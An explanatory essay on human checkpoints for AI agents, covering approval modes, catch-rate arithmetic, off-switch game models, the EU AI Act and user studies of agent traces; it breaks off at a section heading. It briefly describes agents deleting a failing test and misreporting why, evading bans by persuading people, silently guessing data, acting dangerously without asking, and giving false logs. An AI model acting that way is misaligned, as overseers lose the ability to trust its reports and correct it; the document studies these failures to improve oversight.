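# Human oversight of autonomous AI agents: the case that it improves transparency and control, and the evidence

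## What a human checkpoint is and where it can sit

Human oversight of AI agents means having people approve, watch or review what the agents do, so that someone can notice a mistake and stop or repair it. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal through many steps and chooses the steps itself. Today it is usually a large language model with software tools that let it run commands, edit files, send messages and spend money. Unlike a chatbot's bad answer, which a reader can ignore, an agent's bad command has usually changed something before anyone reads about it.

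The overseer is the person who approves, watches or reviews an agent's work. This is often the user, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes how agents that ask for approval as they work blur the line between user and overseer. A checkpoint is any point at which the overseer can inspect an agent's plan, action or result and accept, reject or change it. Some engineers use the word more narrowly. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026), for example, reserves it for a point at which the software pauses until a person gives permission, clarification or other input. The wider sense suits agents better because it also covers the rules people write beforehand and the reading they do afterwards, which are a large part of oversight.

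### One task, five places to step in

Suppose a developer at an online shop has to fix a bug that refunds too little sales tax to customers who return part of an order. She gives the job to Claude Code, a coding agent that Anthropic documents in some detail.

Before she types the request, she can set rules. A deny rule blocks an action outright, an ask rule forces a prompt, and an allow rule lets an action through without one. She denies every command that touches the live customer database. She also keeps an instruction file in the project that explains how the shop's code fits together. The deny rule is the stronger precaution because software enforces it in every mode, even the one that skips nearly all prompts, whereas the model may fail to follow the instruction file. People vary a lot in how many of these precautions they take. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026),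 Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, who work at Microsoft, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them also at Microsoft. One kept a list of things the agent must never delete, another called the instruction file the most important asset, and a third had barely changed the settings.

The next checkpoint is plan approval. In plan mode, the agent reads the refund code, runs a few commands to explore and writes down what it will change. The software ordinarily blocks edits to the code until the developer accepts the plan. This plan has four steps: correct the tax formula, add a column to the orders table, write new tests and delete the old ones. She dislikes the last step, so she opens the plan in her text editor and deletes it. Objecting is easy at this point because she has a page to read instead of several hundred lines of code, and the agent has not yet edited anything. However, she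 is approving only what the agent intends to do. The option she picks on the approval menu also determines how much she will see from then on. One option hands the individual steps to an automated check, while another has her review each edit herself. Developers in the interviews also used this stage to ask the agent to explain why it planned to use two classes, to write the few crucial lines themselves and give them to the agent, or to cut the task into pieces small enough to test one by one.

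Most people picture a human in the loop as someone who approves each action. Claude Code's Manual mode works much like this, pausing before most actions that edit a file, run a command or reach the network, and showing a prompt to allow or deny. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) calls these prompts runtime permission requests. For example, a developer might allow the agent to run the tests, then look up an unfamiliar package before allowing the agent to install it from the internet. In recent versions, interactive sessions start by default in auto mode instead, where a second model acts as an automated reviewer and blocks actions that go beyond the request, target unfamiliar infrastructure or seem to follow hostile text the agent has come across. The developer still gets a prompt for any action covered by an ask rule she has written.

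She can also watch the agent's commands and stated reasons as it works, and interrupt it. Few of the interviewed developers monitored the agent carefully. Most never set out to read its reasoning as it appeared and relied on rough cues, such as a run taking unusually long. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that their interviewees had already divided the work into such small pieces that watching was hardly worth it. That is plausible for short jobs, but it fits less well with the longer runs that have followed the interviews, which took place in July and August 2025. Luo and Leon-Garcia cite a 25-hour run by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

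Finally, the agent reports that it has finished, and the developer reads the diff, a list of every line it added or removed. She tests a refund by hand and asks the agent to redo one function. Claude Code has a mode for this way of working, which allows file edits without approval so that developers can review them later. The interviewed developers talked about reviewing work afterwards more than any other form of oversight. They read more closely when the stakes were higher. One approved "every single line" of code that had to fit into a larger system, while another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a demo.

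Salerno and colleagues found much the same spread in 18 interviews and a survey of 115 practitioners. Practitioners set limits in advance, followed the work as it happened or reviewed the result, and they checked more closely when the task mattered more or they trusted the agent less. An outsider therefore learns very little from hearing that there is "a human in the loop" without knowing where that person sits. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) makes this point about agents in general, since each position gives the person different information and a different workload. It also identifies a false checkpoint, in which an opaque agent asks only after it has done something irreversible, which amounts to "notification rather than control."

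### In the loop and on the loop

Discussions of where people sit mostly use two phrases. A person is *in the loop* if nothing proceeds without them, and *on the loop* if the system runs by default while they watch and can intervene. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* traces the older phrase, "in the loop", to aviation, where a person must prevent accidents, to autonomous weapons, where a person must authorise force, and to machine learning, where people supply the feedback that trains a model. Writers still shift between these meanings when they use the phrase.

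In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. The difference is what happens if the person does nothing. Suppose the agent is ready to send its code to the shop's live servers while the developer is at lunch. If the software waits for her approval, she is in the loop, and the code will still be waiting when she comes back. If it gives her sixty seconds to cancel and then goes ahead, she is on the loop for only that minute, and the code goes live while she is away. Baum and Laux rightly argue that the person's role differs in kind between these two designs, and they object to a well-known scale of automation levels that puts the designs on neighbouring steps, as if the second were just slightly more automated.

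By this test, plan approval and per-action approval are gates, and live monitoring is a switch. Baum and Laux also count rules set in advance as on the loop, because the person shapes what the system may do without being present when it acts. They call this mode anticipatory. Whether review afterwards is a gate depends on whether the developer can step in before the change takes effect, not on how many hours have passed. If the agent's edits cannot reach the live shop until she merges them, her reading of the diff is a gate on the release. If the agent has already deployed the code, the same reading can at best lead to a repair and better rules for next time.

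A gate guarantees that a person takes part, but Baum and Laux resist ranking it above a switch for that reason. They define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared to monitor the system and in a position to intervene, so as to reduce its risks substantially. Someone who must click "approve" for every decision but judges none of them is in the loop without overseeing anything, while an attentive person with a switch can meet the definition.

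### Transparency and control

Human checkpoints are meant to improve both transparency and control. Transparency is how well an overseer can find out what an agent did or will do, and why. Control is the overseer's ability to change the outcome by stopping, correcting or reversing the agent's actions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer, Miller and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as a cycle in which people monitor a system, decide whether something is wrong and intervene. Monitoring requires transparency and intervention requires control, and a system can easily provide one without the other.

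Take a full log that the overseer reads too late. At two in the afternoon the agent runs a clean-up script and deletes 4,000 customer records. The log is excellent. It holds the exact command, the time and the agent's stated reason, which is that the records looked like test data. The developer opens it at five. She understands the incident completely and can do nothing about it, because the shop keeps no backups. (With a backup from that morning she would have had a good deal of control, even three hours late. Control depends on whether actions are reversible as well as on how fast the overseer is.)

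Suppose she has a stop button but cannot see what the agent is doing. The agent has spent forty minutes on a job that normally takes ten, and the screen shows only a progress indicator. She presses stop and the agent stops, so she has control in the plain sense that she changed the outcome. But she cannot tell whether she ended a runaway loop or interrupted a slow but correct conversion of the orders table, leaving half its rows in the new format and half in the old.

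### Counting what a reviewer catches

Judging whether a checkpoint works takes three numbers. Prevalence is the share of reviewed items that are bad. The catch rate is the share of bad items that the reviewer stops. The false block rate is the share of acceptable items that the reviewer stops. The catch rate and the false block rate are only meaningful together, because a reviewer who stops everything has a perfect catch rate but is useless.

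In the invented example below, three reviewers each see the same 1,000 requests from an agent. Thirty of the requests are bad, so prevalence is 3%.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad requests stopped, of 30 | 30 | 15 | 0 |
| Acceptable requests stopped, of 970 | 0 | 15 | 30 |
| Catch rate | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| False block rate | 0% | 1.5% | 3.1% |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% | 97% |

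Reviewer A made no mistakes. Reviewer C let every bad request through and stopped only harmless ones. All three reviewers approved 970 of 1,000 requests, so someone who knew only the approval rate could not tell them apart.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. The company takes this high rate as a sign that many people click through by reflex, though it grants that most of the prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. It may well be right about the reflex, but the approval rate alone can't show this, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 3% were bad.

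The share of requests that a reviewer stops equals the prevalence of bad requests times the catch rate, plus the share of acceptable requests times the false block rate. The approval rate determines only this total. Someone who also knows the prevalence can calculate the highest possible catch rate by assuming that every stopped request was bad. If one request in ten were bad, a reviewer who approved 97% of all requests could have caught at most 30% of the bad ones. Measuring the actual catch rate requires knowing independently which requests were bad, which in practice usually means planting some.

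Low prevalence also means that even a fairly accurate reviewer can block more acceptable requests than bad ones. A reviewer who catches 90% of bad requests and wrongly blocks 5% of acceptable ones would stop 27 bad requests and about 49 acceptable ones among the same 1,000. Nearly two out of three interventions would be mistakes, each holding up work that somebody wanted done.

### Who asks for oversight

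The best-known legal requirement for human oversight is Article 14 of the EU AI Act. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, it covers only "high-risk" AI systems, a legal category that includes software that screens job applicants. A coding agent that repairs a shop's refund page is not high-risk merely because it is an agent. The provider of a high-risk system, meaning the company that develops it or has it developed, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context.

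Much of the article concerns either transparency or control. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output, and to halt the system "in a safe state", which bears directly on the half-converted orders table. The provider must also enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on what a machine produces. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, doubt that awareness addresses the problem, and argue that the Act's focus on providers does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias.

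Article 14 does not require a person to approve every action. Baum and Laux read its standard of effective oversight as requiring a working switch. The article's one clear requirement for human approval before action covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, except where the law treats this requirement as disproportionate for purposes such as policing and border control.

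None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a July 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, applies the rules from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products of Annex I. Systems already on the market by those dates are generally covered only if their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of high-risk systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

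The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities has no legal force, but it deals with agents directly. It came out of a May 2026 meeting in Singapore and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including AI companies, government safety institutes and universities. A companion report lists ten principles for managing the risks of agents. The ability to interrupt an agent and the ability to understand one are separate principles, numbers 8 and 9, and human oversight is the tenth.

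Principle 10 acknowledges that as agents take on longer and more complex chains of action, "it becomes impossible for humans to approve each action." It proposes putting human decisions at defined points, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is, and combining approval prompts with live monitoring, batch review and help from other AI systems. Singapore's own framework for agents, which the companion report cites, suggests where these points might be: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and any boundary the user has set.

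Principle 10 would also let agents earn more freedom, with fewer approvals once they have shown themselves reliable. That is sensible, but it depends on someone having measured that reliability, and an approval rate alone doesn't measure it. If 970 of an agent's last thousand requests were approved, the agent may have a good record and a careful overseer, or it may have had a reviewer like Reviewer C.

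## The argument that checkpoints give transparency and control

AI agents sometimes do things their users do not want. The main argument for human checkpoints is that a person who sees such an action before it takes effect can stop it, and checking an action that turns out to be fine takes only a few seconds. OpenAI made this argument in 2023, when agents could do far less than they can now. Its white paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, called the user's approval "a standard way to limit egregious failures."

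Shavit and colleagues imagine someone who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent instead buys her an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and she notices too late to get a refund. A prompt before the purchase would almost certainly have saved her the money. But this is about the easiest kind of mistake to catch, because the purchase can be described in one line and anyone who reads it can see that it is wrong. Approval is also only part of the seven practices the paper proposes, and it warns that all seven together would not fully address the risks of the AI systems of the day.

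Mitchell, Ghosh and two colleagues, all at the AI company Hugging Face, go further in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They conclude that risks to people grow with the control that users give up, and that semi-autonomous systems, which leave people some control, offer a better balance of risk and benefit. To reach this conclusion, they sort AI systems into five levels, from those where the model's output has no effect on what the program does next to those where the model writes new code and runs it. They then consider how moving up the levels affects 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety. Their historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people checked one warning system against another and found the error.

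The example supports human judgment, but those people could check a second warning system, while someone who approves an agent's command often has only the agent's own account of it. Even if giving up control raises the risk, it also doesn't follow that an approval prompt gives the control back. Mitchell and colleagues mention the opposing hope that powerful AI could make up for human error and irrationality. They reply that people should always keep some control, but they offer no evidence on how well people use that control.

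### Five links

A checkpoint averts a harm only if five things happen in a row:

1. The checkpoint shows the overseer the action that matters.
2. She understands what the action will do.
3. She recognises that it is wrong.
4. She can stop or change it in time.
5. The correction holds.

In the online shop example, the developer's agent is trying to free up disk space, and a prompt asks her to allow a script called "cleanup". The prompt shows the script's name but not its contents, so she has not really seen the action yet. If she opens the script, she still has to work out that "orphaned assets" means old product photos. Even if she understands that, she may see nothing wrong with deleting them unless she remembers that the shop's lawyer has asked everyone to keep old photos because of a dispute with a supplier. If she does remember, she has to press "deny" before the script runs. The agent,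 which still has to free up space, must then not delete the same photos with a different command ten minutes later.

Transparency requires the agent to show what it is doing and the overseer to understand it, and control requires the overseer to stop the agent in time and make a correction that lasts. The overseer also has to recognise the mistake, which takes judgment, and a company can build excellent logs and an excellent stop button without improving that judgment.

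The chance that the overseer averts a harm this way is the product of five conditional chances:

P(averted) = P(shown) × P(understood | shown) × P(recognised | understood) × P(stopped | recognised) × P(holds | stopped)

The vertical bar means "given that everything before it went right". If each of the five links holds 80% of the time, they all hold 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of the time. About two out of three harms still happen, although no single link looks especially bad. Making one link perfect raises the 33% only to 41%.

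In practice, the links are unlikely to be equally strong. Suppose four of them hold 95% of the time and the overseer recognises only 20% of the mistakes that she sees and understands. The whole chain then holds about 16% of the time. Perfecting the four strong links would raise that to 20%, while doubling her recognition rate would raise it to 33%. A company that responds to an incident by adding more detail to the log may therefore leave the weakest link unchanged.

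Multiplying the rates is valid even if the steps influence each other, as long as each rate is conditional on the steps before it. A recognition rate meets this condition if it comes from an experiment that showed participants the whole script and explained it to them. A catch rate from ordinary work can't be used in its place, because it already includes cases in which people never saw the relevant line. The product also leaves out disasters prevented by luck, for example when an overseer denies a command because it looks long and strange, without understanding what it would have done.

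Shavit and colleagues anticipated several of the weak links. They asked how a company could ensure that users have enough context to understand what they are approving, and noted that people who must approve many decisions have to make each one quickly. They worried that review could become a "rubber stamp" and raised minimum review times as a possible remedy. They recommended that actions people can review only afterwards be easier to reverse than actions that need approval. They also pointed out that a correction might not hold, because an agent could get around a ban by emailing a person and persuading them to do the forbidden thing.

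Mitchell and colleagues add that operations that look safe individually can combine into something harmful. This is a particular problem for per-action approval, because an overseer could understand every action correctly and still miss the harm if no single prompt shows it.

### What only the user knows

The developer's one clear advantage over the agent in the example was that she knew about the lawyer's request. Such knowledge is probably the best reason to involve the user rather than a second AI model or a stranger with more technical skill. A more capable agent would read the code better than she does, but it would not know about a conversation that nobody wrote down.

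People also leave out most of what they want when they give instructions. Shavit and colleagues write that users don't want to "tell their life story just to get help baking a cake." They suggest giving agents sensible defaults, such as assuming that users would rather not spend money, and training agents to ask when unsure what the user intends. They acknowledge that agents that ask too often become hard to use.

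This argument supports some checkpoints much better than others. The developer can answer "Does anyone still need the old product photos?" from what she knows, but to answer "Allow this script to run?" she mostly has to rely on her ability to read code, which may well be worse than the agent's. Plan approval is closer to the first, more useful kind of question, since a plan is usually about what the work is meant to achieve. She could also have written the lawyer's request into the agent's instruction file, if it had occurred to her that photos would come up.

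### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) gives the best-known formal version of the argument. A robot is considering a single action, which has some value U to the person it works for. U can be negative, and the robot knows only how likely the different values are. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or announce the action and wait while the person either allows it or switches the robot off.

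Acting immediately is worth E[U], the average of U weighted by probability. A robot that decides without the person can therefore get max(E[U], 0), the larger of E[U] and zero. If it instead waits for a rational person who knows U, she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. This is never less than max(E[U], 0), because max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and zero, so its average is at least as large as both E[U] and zero. If U could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the standard theorem in decision theory that free information never lowers a rational decision-maker's expected payoff.

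"The Off-Switch Game" (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) examines whether a robot would have a reason to leave its own off switch working. It compares the expected result when a person can decide whether the robot proceeds with the expected result when the robot decides alone. The same comparison shows how much a checkpoint is worth to the person who reviews the agent's action.

Suppose that an agent's action saves the developer one hour with probability 0.9 (U = +1) and causes her twenty hours of repairs with probability 0.1 (U = −20). Without review, she loses an average of 1.1 hours per action (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1). With perfect review, which lets through all the good actions and none of the bad ones, she gains an average of 0.9 hours.

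A less impressive overseer blocks 3% of the good actions and catches 15% of the bad ones. She lets through 97% of the good and 85% of the bad:

0.9 × 0.97 × 1 − 0.1 × 0.85 × 20 ≈ −0.83

Her review saves about 16 minutes per action compared with no review, but leaving the agent off would be better still, with a net of 0 minutes. If she keeps blocking 3% of good actions, she has to catch about 56% of the bad ones before the agent is worth running. Five links that each hold 80% of the time fall well short of that, and each would have to hold about 89% of the time to reach it.

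Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider overseers who make mistakes. If the overseer lets through an action of value U with probability π(U), waiting for her is worth E[π(U) × U]. If she approves the same share of actions whatever their value, waiting is worth a fixed fraction of E[U]. That falls between the value of running the agent unreviewed and the value of leaving it off, so it never beats the better of the two. Someone who approved 97% of the actions above at random would get an expected value of −1.07. The overseer adds value only to the extent that her approvals depend on whether the action is good.

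When the robot's uncertainty about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they show that the advantage of waiting over the robot's best choice on its own is

σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C)

Here π′(U) measures how fast the person's chance of approving rises as the action gets better, and C is the event that she overrules what the robot would have done. Waiting is worth more when the robot is very uncertain and her approvals closely track the merits of the action. It is worth less when the robot already has good reason to expect a particular result and she often overrules it anyway. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where the car has little uncertainty about its task and it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a prominent off switch.

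Later work considers people who make mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers arbitrary beliefs and arbitrary patterns of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) examines how much value a robot loses by always obeying a fallible person. It also warns that letting the robot decide when to disobey can easily lead to bad results if its model of the person is wrong.

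### When the agent has seen more than the overseer

The original off-switch game assumes a rational person who knows what the agent's action is worth. A developer asked to approve an action usually doesn't know this, because she has read one sentence about it and the agent has read two hundred files. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) therefore gives each side information that the other lacks.

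In the paper's main example, a user wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The agent has code that works on just one of the two versions, and only the agent knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the right code has a payoff of +3 on version 1.0 and +5 on version 2.0. Running version 2.0 code on version 1.0 crashes the system, for a payoff of -5, and running version 1.0 code on version 2.0 fails harmlessly, for a payoff of -1.

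| How they decide | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| The agent decides alone | 0.5 |
| The agent always asks, and the user doesn't know which code it has | 1 |
| The agent runs old code at once and asks only about modern code | 1.75 |
| The agent always asks and says which code it has | 2 |

Garber and colleagues work out the two middle rows, and the other two follow from the same payoffs. The user's private knowledge is valuable, since asking her without identifying the code yields twice as much as leaving her out. Asking less often yields even more. If only modern code reaches her, she can infer from being asked that the code is modern, and safely refuse it on the old system. Telling her in the prompt which kind of code it is yields the most.

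They also prove that if the person's information adds nothing to the agent's, the agent can do as well as possible without ever asking. The proof assumes that asking has no downside and that the agent wants exactly what the person wants. Checking that second assumption is one of the main reasons to have an overseer, so the result doesn't justify removing overseers from very well-informed agents.

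*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) builds on *The Oversight Game* (2025), in which an agent chooses between acting and asking while a person chooses between trusting the agent and overseeing it. In Tong's example, a warehouse robot plans to grab an item from a high shelf at speed. This is worth +430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. The robot's sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed, but the floor operator can't see the sensor data and puts the chance of a hazard at 30%. By her estimate, the grab is worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49, so she would approve it. The robot can predict her answer, and asking subtracts 100 from the payoff, so it makes the dangerous grab without asking.

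The operator would approve a harmful action because approving is the correct decision given what she knows. Tong describes the same problem for a chief executive with no technical background who supervises a coding agent. The agent proposes to rewrite the login system and has found a hidden timing bug that the rewrite would expose. The executive cannot find the bug herself, however carefully she reads the request.

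If the warehouse operator knows that the robot asks only when something is wrong, she can stop it every time it asks. With Tong's numbers, this raises the average payoff from 49 to 271, even after deducting the penalty for asking. An agent that asks before every command loses this advantage, because its prompts look the same whether the shelf is sound or about to fall, unless they mention the bracket.

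### Who answers for the damage

Some people want a human checkpoint so that someone is responsible for what the agent does, a reason that has little to do with how many errors the checkpoint catches. Shavit and colleagues hold that at least one "human entity", which may be a company, should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm an agent causes, so that someone has an incentive to prevent it. In the case of the plane ticket, they find several parties that might be held accountable. The developer of the model could have made it more reliable, the company that deployed it could have required approval, the user could have done the purchasing herself, and the airline could have insisted on a human buyer's consent. Each party can blame the others, and Shavit and colleagues warn that in the worst case the blame falls on someone who could not reasonably have prevented the harm.

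In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that when an automated system has an accident, the nearest human operator tends to absorb the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology. Elish calls this a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of the cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Cooling water drained away through a valve that had stuck open. The control room had no direct gauge for the level of cooling water in a crucial tank, so the operators judged it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error. Elish agrees that the operators made things worse, but the control room's instruments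 had not shown them what was happening, and managers had ignored trouble with the plant's filters for some time.

The pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, got information that was arguably worse than none. They had pulled the nose up so steeply that the computer rejected its readings as invalid and turned off the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. American news coverage focused on the pilots. US aviation rules also make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, and have done so for decades, while computers have taken over more and more of the flying.

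A 2015 proposal from the carmaker Tesla is closer to an agent's permission prompt. Tesla suggested that before a car changed lanes by itself, the driver should approve the manoeuvre by clicking the turn signal. The click would establish that the driver had agreed, but not whether they had looked in the mirror. An approval log for an AI agent has the same limitation.

Operators don't always take the blame. Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s while its display indicated that no dose had been delivered. Newspapers blamed the computer. The accidents came to light slowly, and months of inquiry had already traced the fault to the manufacturer by the time the public learned of them. An operator is much more likely to be blamed after a sudden, well-publicised accident.

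These problems are a good reason not to automatically blame the person who clicked "allow" for an agent's mistakes, though someone may still need to answer for them. Blaming someone can only improve what that person controls. Holding the developer responsible may well encourage her to read more slowly and ask more questions. But she can't make the prompt show the contents of a script, and she can't read every prompt slowly if her employer gives her four hundred a day. The companies that build and deploy the agent control those things, and a rule that puts all the blame on her gives them less reason to fix anything.

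### Weak review or no review

Ben Green (2021) takes the objection further. He surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and found two flaws. First, people generally can't do the oversight the policies expect of them. Second, because officials assume that people can, the policies make it easier to adopt algorithms that should never be used, and let vendors and agencies avoid accountability for the harm those algorithms cause. One of his examples is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a computer-generated risk score at sentencing, partly because a judge remained free to disagree with it. Green still holds much the same view of overseers. In *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), an item on the website of the University of Michigan's Ford School of Public Policy, he points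 out that overseers work to tight schedules and have many cases to review.

Weak review is still better than none. In the invented case above, an overseer who caught only 15% of the bad actions improved the result from −1.1 to −0.83 per action. But Green is worried about systems that would not be running at all if nobody could claim to oversee them. Compared with leaving the agent off, running it with this overseer loses 0.83 per action.

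The overseer should be compared with what would happen without it, and the size of its effect depends on how often the agent takes bad actions. The table varies only the share of bad actions, with the same payoffs and the same weak overseer.

| Share of actions that are bad | Agent off | No review | Weak review | Perfect review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | −1.10 | −0.83 | 0.90 |
| 5% | 0 | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.95 |
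| 1% | 0 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.99 |

If 10% of the agent's actions are bad, the defenders of weak review are right about a shop that will run the agent regardless, and Green is right about a shop that runs it only because a developer will be approving each action. At 5%, weak review makes the agent just worth running when it otherwise wouldn't be. This happens only when between about 4.8% and 5.4% of actions are bad. At 1%, the agent is worth running without review, and the overseer makes almost no difference, because the shop gains about as much from the few bad actions she catches as it loses from the good ones she blocks. Once the shop counts her time, it would do better without her.

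These figures depend on the invented payoffs. If a bad action wasted two thousand hours rather than twenty, even a 15% catch rate would be valuable when bad actions were much rarer, but using the agent at all would also be much harder to justify.

Green wants to shift the burden of proof to the institution rather than simply remove the human overseers. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and produce evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve that case before the agency could use the algorithm. The nearest equivalent for a company with AI agents would be to measure its reviewers' catch rate before relying on them. If that rate were 15%, the company could still keep its reviewers, but it could hardly cite them as the reason for deploying the agent. In 2023, Shavit and colleagues listed how to evaluate the effectiveness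 of human oversight among their open questions.

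## Whether checkpoints make an agent's decisions understandable

An overseer can judge an action only if the checkpoint shows it to her and she understands what it will do. Calling an agent "transparent" doesn't establish whether both conditions are met, because the word has three different meanings.

### Three meanings of transparency

An agent is transparent in the weakest sense if a record of its work exists. It is transparent in a stronger sense if a person can also understand that record in the time available, and in the strongest sense if the record is also faithful, meaning that it gives the reasons the agent actually acted on.

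Suppose the online shop's coding agent deletes a test from the refund code, and the deletion is recorded on line 2,140 of a 3,000-line log. If the developer finds the line and works out which refunds the shop will no longer test, she understands the deletion. The agent wrote beside it that the test duplicated another one. That may be true, but the test was also failing, and an agent that has to make every test pass can finish sooner by deleting it. To find out the real reason, the developer could repair the test, run the job again and see whether the agent still deletes it, but she is unlikely to do that in the middle of a workday.

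The source of each line in a trace also matters. Software automatically records some lines, such as the exact commands, and the model writes the rest, including its reasons, its summaries of groups of steps and its final report. The command log is usually accurate but hard to read. The model's text is much easier to read, but it can be wrong about what happened as well as why.

### A pause adds time, not information

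When an agent stops for approval, the overseer gets a chance to think, but she learns only what the prompt or the trace contains. Say the agent wants to email a list of refunds to the shop's finance group. The prompt shows the group's name and the attachment, but not that an outside accountant joined the group last month. Making the request easier to deny would not give her that information. Effective oversight therefore requires a good deal of transparency beforehand. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) similarly argues that researchers need to know what is in agents' summaries of their own work before asking how people read them.

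Checkpoints can also help people understand an agent's decisions to some extent. Plan approval makes the agent write down a plan that might not otherwise exist, and a pause gives the overseer time to open a script or ask a question. Agents can also use a checkpoint to raise something the user hadn't thought of. The best evidence on how much people learn from checkpoints comes from three small studies.

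### What people missed with the full trace

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested how well people find errors in the work of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that uses a web browser. Each of the three studies had 12 participants, all of them employees of a large technology firm who knew something about agents. (Eight people took part in both the first and the second study.)

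Magentic-UI has most of the checkpoints a user might want. Users can edit its plan, watch the browser live, take over the mouse and approve irreversible actions. Its trace describes each action, summarises groups of actions and links them to screenshots.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once, asking the agent to put a Hawaiian pizza in an online shopping cart, list every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, and work out how much a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems, the person and the agent together got the wrong result in 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe lists and 10 of 12 aquarium calculations.

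In the one failed pizza order, the log was easy to understand but false. A participant had added garlic puffs and fries. According to the log, the cart held three items, and the participant read this and believed it, but the browser showed only two. In most of the failed recipe searches, the agent never scrolled down to the examples in the appetiser section, although its heading was visible on the screen.

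The aquarium task went worst. In six runs the agent couldn't find the youth ticket price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. The price also depended on whether the family lived in Washington state, and the agent assumed they didn't live there. Only two participants became aware of this assumption, one because they happened to be watching at the right moment and the other because the agent asked about it. In the second case, the checkpoint made a hidden decision visible because the question was about the decision itself.

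These failure counts combine the agent's mistakes with the participants' failure to notice or fix them, so they don't measure how often participants caught errors. The researchers also marked generously. Only one recipe list was exactly right. Three more were incomplete but reasonable, and in another case the participant saw the error but thought the list was good enough.

Nine of the 12 participants found the text, screenshots or plans too long, repetitive or hard to break into meaningful parts. One participant noticed that the agent was taking aquarium prices from somewhere other than the official website and said this rather defeated the point, but decided to trust it anyway.

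### Flowchart, citation and specification

When a trace is too long, the obvious remedy is to shorten it. In the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made three kinds of summary by hand and asked participants to judge answers the agent had already produced.

The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The citation display was a short written justification of the answer, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. The specification display listed what had to be true for the answer to be correct, marked whether the agent had met each requirement, and listed the agent's assumptions, for example that the family would not want guest passes. The full trace remained available next to all three.

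| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6 min 31 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6 min 30 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8 min 45 s |

The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 of 23 judgments, which is a small sample. Each display had a different set of tasks, so the tasks shown with the specification may have been easier. People who read the specification also spent over two minutes longer on each answer and returned to the full trace more often, which could explain some of the difference.

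Still, there is good reason to expect a flowchart to do badly, because a box labelled "look up ticket prices" looks the same whether the agent found the youth price or made it up. A list of assumptions gives the agent an obvious place to record the guess. One participant ranked the specification first because it showed what the agent had been unable to find, while the other two displays made the results look more reliable than they were.

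Participants' opinions were a poor predictor of what they would use. On average, they ranked the full Magentic-UI trace best of the four for checking an answer but liked it least.

### Faster and more confident, but no more accurate

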